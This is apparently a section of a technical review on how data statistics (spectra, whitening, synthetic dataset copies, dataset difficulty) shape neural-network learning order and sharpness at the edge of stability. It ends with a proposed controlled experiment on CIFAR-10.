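When a dataset has more images than dimensions, whitening removes only part of the usable information. By one count, 5,000 inputs with 3,072 dimensions contain about 10.6 million usable numbers before whitening and 5.9 million after. For 50,000 inputs, the counts are 149 million and 144 million, so almost nothing is lost. Yet on CIFAR-10, fully connected networks did 20% worse on whitened images at the largest dataset size, where examples outnumbered dimensions about ten to one. Lost information probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but the order of learning may. On the original images, a network fits the high-variance directions first, so training can stop before it fits the noise in the low-variance ones. On whitened images, it fits signal and noise at the same speed.

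Whitening also made training much faster. At large dataset sizes, the fully connected networks reached a fixed training accuracy in about a hundredth as many passes through the data. But Wadia and colleagues used the same learning rate for whitened and unwhitened data, and whitening changes the curvature of the loss, so the speedup reflects both the flatter spectrum and the change in scale.

A later experiment seems to contradict the speed-up. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) writes each image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude, or strength, and a phase, or position. If a pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere in an image, the average squared amplitudes are the eigenvalues of the covariance, and the phases contain everything else, including edges. The task was to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, and the team made three versions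 of it:

- the original patches
- patches with every amplitude set to 1, which flattens the spectrum
- patches in which lace has the amplitudes of cotton, so that the spectrum stays steep but says nothing about the class

All images had the same overall length, and each curve averaged eight random starts. Flattening the amplitudes greatly delayed the first fall in test loss. Part of the delay must come from losing the class information in the amplitudes, but networks learned the third version much sooner than the flat one, even though it also lacks that information. This supports the paper's theoretical result, described earlier, that a steep spectrum can help a network learn features that cannot be identified from the spectrum.

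Wadia and colleagues counted the passes needed to fit a training set, which a network can do by memorising, while the texture experiment timed the first improvement on new images. Setting every amplitude in every image to 1 is also a more drastic edit than whitening, which equalises only the averages. Anyone claiming that flattening "speeds up" or "slows down" learning needs to specify the measure of learning and the kind of flattening.

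The theory behind the texture experiment covers a single unit that has to detect a change in the phases. If the unit's N inputs have a flat spectrum, one-pass training provably fails with far fewer than N³ examples, which is about 17 million for a 16 × 16 patch. Simulations support the conjecture that a steep spectrum reduces the number of examples needed to roughly N.

### Simplified copies of image datasets

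Researchers can build copies of a real dataset that keep only some of its statistics. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) made three such copies of CIFAR-10 for *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. The simplest replaced each class with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The second used images from ten generative networks, one trained on each class. For the third, a trained classifier labelled images from a diffusion model. The team trained a ResNet18 on each copy and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images throughout training.

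| Training data | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, one mean and covariance per class | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | About 2,000 |

With 128 images per step, 50 steps use 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set. Over those steps, training on noise would have had about the same effect. Refinetti and colleagues conclude that networks use simple statistics of the data first and more complex ones later, a tendency called the distributional simplicity bias. They found it in several convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet.

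They could follow the process exactly in a single unit trained on two classes. Its weights first pointed along the difference between the class means, then turned towards the best direction given the means and covariances, and finally responded to fourth-order statistics, which are zero for Gaussian data once the covariance is accounted for. The unit's decision boundary stayed linear, so it was using more complex statistics without computing a more complex function.

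A two-layer fully connected network eventually did better on real images after training on the less realistic Gaussian copy than after training on images from generative networks. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that accurate means and covariances matter more to such a network than the extra detail in the generated images. The runs for each architecture started from the same weights and differed only in the order and augmentation of the images, so the spread between them understates the true uncertainty.

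Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the test by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones during training. One edit gave each pixel the distribution of values it has in another class, while leaving the correlations between pixels largely intact. A dog edited this way to match goldfish still looks like a dog, with a reddish tint. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign such images to the class that supplied the pixel values, most strongly at around 512 steps. This tendency disappeared later in training. The loss on random images with the same means and covariances as the real classes fell early in training and then rose again.

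This design is better for studying ordinary training because the network never trains on artificial data. It also extends to text, where Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of short token sequences play the same role as means and covariances do for images. On text sampled from a bigram model, the loss of the Pythia language models fell, rose and then fell again during training. The second fall occurred because the models had learned to infer the bigram pattern from earlier text in the same input. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order of learning in image-denoising networks, which began to use statistics beyond the covariance only after about 1,000 training steps.

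A Gaussian copy can match real data for the first 50 training steps and still be a poor guide to sharpness at the edge of stability, which a network may reach much later. These experiments also tracked accuracy and loss, and two datasets that give the same accuracy can produce different curvature.

### Edits that reveal the label

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) tests whether a network needs the simple statistics at all. Quirke and Belrose edited images so that every class had the same mean, or the same mean and covariance, while changing the images as little as possible. They measured difficulty as the area under the curve of validation loss against the number of training examples, so a larger area means slower learning. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with standardised pixels.

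| Student | Original images | Equal class means | Equal class means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2, a vision transformer | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

The first two rows are what we would expect if networks rely on means and covariances. The last row is surprising because removing information made the task three times easier. This happened because Quirke and Belrose had to transform each class differently to equalise the covariances. Pixel values originally lie between fixed limits, so the possible images fill a box, and each transformation tilts and stretches that box differently. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to identify the class from the shape of its box. In the runs on CIFAR-10, the loss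 stayed high for about 16 passes and then fell sharply.

Any edit that depends on the label carries this risk. The texture experiment edited only the lace images, giving them the amplitudes of cotton, so traces of the edit could explain some of the fast learning. The team's ImageNet version is safer because it gave every training image the same average amplitudes, whatever its class. A ResNet18 again learned these images sooner than flattened ones, so leaked labels are an unlikely explanation.

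### Dataset size and difficulty

Sharpness rises further on larger datasets, but changing the number of examples changes many other properties. Yoo and colleagues (2025) proposed a single number for how hard a dataset is to fit. Take the singular value decomposition of the inputs, with singular values σᵢ, and let dᵢ be the component of the targets along the ith singular direction. The dataset difficulty is

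Q = Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ².

To fit the targets, a linear model has to move its weights by dᵢ/σᵢ along direction i, so Q is the squared length of the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Targets along a weak direction require larger weights. For example, if the singular values are 10 and 1, a target of length 1 has Q = 0.01 along the strong direction and Q = 1 along the weak one.

Yoo and colleagues calculated Q for pairs of classes from three real datasets.

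| Dataset | 100 examples | 300 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 0.22 | 1.70 | 44.4 |
| House numbers, 3 and 5 | 1.16 | 21.1 | 859 |
| Spoken words, "yes" and "no" | 0.26 | 1.67 | 26.3 |

For a linear network with D layers, one unit per hidden layer and equal weight in every layer, they proved that training with very small steps ends at a sharpness close to

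(σ₁²/P) Q^((D−1)/D),

where P is the number of examples. On the cat and dog images, σ₁²/P stays near 780 at all three sizes, so nearly all of the predicted rise with dataset size comes from Q. The formula also implies that depth has no fixed effect. Going from two layers to five lowers the predicted sharpness from 365 to 231 with 100 images, where Q is below 1, and raises it from about 5,200 to 16,400 with 1,000 images.

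For the random dataset, the average Q is P/(d − P − 1) when the number of examples, P, is smaller than the number of input dimensions, d. With d = 3,072, this rises from 0.034 at 100 examples to 0.48 at 1,000, a factor of 14, compared with about 200 for the cats and dogs. Some growth therefore occurs without any structure in the data, but most of it comes from the photographs or their labels. Shuffling the labels and recalculating Q would separate the effect of the photographs from that of the labels. On random data, Q peaks when P is near d, then falls to 0.07 at 50,000 examples (counting only the part of the targets that a linear model can fit).

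The best evidence for the formula comes from runs with a fixed number of examples. Yoo and colleagues trained wide networks on 50 random subsets of the same size and compared the predicted sharpness with the final sharpness. The correlation was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network on 300 CIFAR-10 images and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network on 100 images of house numbers. Dataset size cannot explain these correlations. But because the prediction includes σ₁ as well as Q, the correlations do not show how much Q contributes by itself.

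Batch size affects sharpness through a different quantity, the squared length of the first layer's weights minus that of the second. Training with very small steps leaves this imbalance unchanged, and a larger imbalance goes with a less sharp final solution. In the two-layer model, stochastic gradient descent increases the imbalance at every step under conditions that held throughout the experiments, and increases it more when batches are small and the learning rate is high. This is consistent with the weaker sharpening seen with small batches, but the proof covers only the change in imbalance at each step, not the final sharpness.

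### Which examples the edge of stability affects

An average over the dataset can hide opposite effects on different examples. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks. They tracked four groups of 50 images:

- typical images, close to the average of their class
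- boundary images, whose nearest neighbours are split between the classes
- input outliers, which the team made by pushing typical images away from the other class by three times the distance between the class averages
- mislabelled images, which are typical images with the wrong label

When sharpness first reached 2/η, Kwag and colleagues split the run into two branches. One kept the learning rate, and the other halved it, which doubled the threshold and temporarily took the network off the edge of stability. The branches share everything up to the split, which makes this an unusually clean intervention. They were compared at equal values of learning rate times steps, to account for the smaller steps in the second branch.

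At the edge of stability, the loss fell faster on input outliers and mislabelled images and more slowly on typical and boundary images. When the network reached the edge, the input outliers' gradient pointed almost exactly along the direction of greatest curvature. To test whether this alignment mattered, the team pushed each outlier equally far in its own random direction. The alignment collapsed and the advantage largely disappeared, so the advantage depends on the outliers pulling the weights in the same direction, not just on their distance from the average.

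The result also depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, whose gradients shrink once the network classifies an example confidently, only the mislabelled images benefited. When the classes were cats and dogs, the boundary images were the farthest from their class averages, and these benefited while the input outliers did not.

The synthetic outliers are extreme, and some have pixel values that no photograph could have. Among all 10,000 training images, the correlation between distance from the class average and alignment with the sharpest direction was −0.11 before the network reached the edge of stability and 0.39 afterward. The effect therefore exists in the ordinary data, but it is weaker. It also weakened as the number of classes grew. The main results are medians over five random starts, but the results on robustness and unusual test images each come from a single run.

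Synthetic inputs may not show this effect at all. The squared length of a Gaussian input with 3,072 independent entries varies by only about 2.6% from example to example, so no example is an outlier in this sense. If the covariance eigenvalues fall as k⁻², the variation is close to 90%, because a few directions account for most of the length. Rescaling the inputs to have a power-law spectrum therefore also creates outliers, which could be another way that a power law leads to irregular sharpness.

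### Structure that the four designs leave out

None of the four designs, as Kalra and colleagues built them, controls Q, which measures how the labels align with the leading input directions. In the random and power-law datasets, the targets are independent of the inputs. In the other two, the inputs are noise with equal variance in every direction, so there are no leading directions. Researchers can vary the alignment by labelling power-law inputs with one of the linear teachers described earlier.

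The designs also don't deliberately include any input statistics beyond the covariance. The hidden manifold model adds some, but it also changes the covariance. The phase model in *A Fourier perspective* adds them without changing the mean or covariance. It starts from Gaussian noise and alters the phase of one wave so that the altered inputs differ from the noise only in statistics of fourth order and above. A student that separates the two kinds of input must have used those higher-order statistics.

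Hierarchy is harder to add. Edges form parts and parts form objects, and the same part can look different from one picture to the next. The random hierarchy model, which Francesco Cagnetta and others introduced in 2023, imitates this with symbols. Its recipe has a fixed set of rules, drawn at random beforehand:

1. Pick one of C classes.
2. Replace the class by one of m possible strings of s symbols. No two classes share a string.
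3. Replace each symbol by one of m strings of s lower-level symbols, again with no sharing, and repeat until there are L levels.
4. Give the student only the bottom row, which has sᴸ symbols, and ask for the class.

With C = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, every input has eight symbols, and each class has 8⁷, or about 2 million, possible inputs. A deep network needs only about C·mᴸ = 4,096 examples to learn the task. The m strings that stand for the same symbol have the same correlation with the class. Once the sample is large enough to reveal those correlations, the network can group the strings and treat each group as one symbol at the next level up.

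Different depths are hard to compare because adding a level also lengthens the input. One solution is to fix the length at 64 symbols and use six levels of pairs, three levels of fours or two levels of eights. With C = m = 8, these need roughly 2 million, 4,096 and 512 examples, respectively. The basic model makes all rules equally likely, so it does not imitate the uneven word frequencies of real text.

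### Controls

The learning rate is the easiest thing to get wrong. In the power-law recipe with A_x = B_x = 1, restoring the variance that the inputs lost multiplies their largest eigenvalue by about 600, and a learning rate that suited the original data will then make training diverge. No choice of scale preserves both the variance and the largest eigenvalue. Kalra and colleagues avoid part of this problem by setting

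η = c/λ₀,

where λ₀ is the sharpness before training, and comparing runs with the same c. This makes the first steps about equally stable. It does not guarantee that both runs reach the edge of stability, because the critical learning rate also depends on the targets. A sweep over c is safer than a single matched value.

The lowest reachable loss also differs between datasets, since a linear student can usually remove more of the variance of real labels than of random ones. Two runs at the same loss may therefore be at very different stages of training, so it is better to compare the fraction of removable loss that remains. Comparing runs after the same number of steps can also mislead, because steep spectra take longer to fit.

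The student should have the same architecture, parameterisation and starting weights on every dataset. Each repeat of the comparison should use a new sample of data as well as new starting weights, because otherwise a chance feature of one sample will appear in every run.

### A worked comparison

One way to test whether the uneven spectrum of photographs causes the dense bands in a two-layer linear student is to take 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, subtract the average image, and make four datasets.

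| Dataset | Inputs | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Photographs | True labels |
| Whitened | Photographs with all singular values made equal | True labels |
| Shuffled | Photographs | The same labels in random order |
| Matched noise | Gaussian noise given the photographs' singular values | Independent noise |

Kalra and colleagues trained on photographs with their true labels, but did not report results for the other three datasets. Replacing the targets in each dataset with their best linear fit before training, then rescaling the result to variance 1, makes the lowest possible loss zero in all four. The part of the targets that a linear fit cannot capture contributes nothing to YXᵀ, so only the change in the targets' scale affects a linear student.

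The next step is to choose the learning rates. If each pixel has variance 1 and the eigenvalues fall with the exponent of about 1.3 measured on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue is around 850. Whitening the data at the same total variance reduces it to 1. The four sweeps should therefore use the same values of c and continue until training diverges.

The same exponent determines how long the runs need to be. The last of the 3,072 eigenvalues is about 0.00003 of the first, so a one-layer student trained at half the largest stable learning rate takes about 24,000 steps to halve the error along that direction, and a run of 10,000 steps is too short. After 200,000 steps, less than 1% of that error would remain, so if sharpness were still drifting, slow learning would be a poor explanation. The real spectrum has an even weaker tail, so the loss along individual directions is also worth recording.

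Finally, the comparison should use a measurement chosen in advance, such as the share of fluctuations in sharpness late in training that are slower than one cycle in ten steps. The whole experiment should be repeated for five samples of images and five sets of starting weights.

Theory predicts the whitened result. With flat inputs and one target of variance 1, a student with an effective width of 1 behaves much like the UV model, so its first fork should appear at a learning rate of 1 and its second at about 1.24. Dense bands there would suggest a mistake in the experiment or a gap in the theory.

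If the original images give bands and the whitened ones give forks, this student needs an uneven spectrum to produce bands. The shuffled set then shows whether the spectrum is enough without the real labels. If that set gives forks, the bands also depend on how the true labels are divided among the strong and weak directions. The matched noise is a check on the procedure, because a linear student should give the same result on it as on the shuffled photographs. If the two results differ by more than the spread between repeats, there is a mistake in the procedure.

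A ReLU student can behave differently on photographs than on synthetic inputs with the same covariance, because photographs have structure beyond their covariance. Training ReLU students on the same four datasets, with the original targets restored, would show how much that structure changes the sharpness when the labels are random. ReLU students produce bands even on flat inputs, so the comparison would have to use the share of slow fluctuations rather than the presence of bands.
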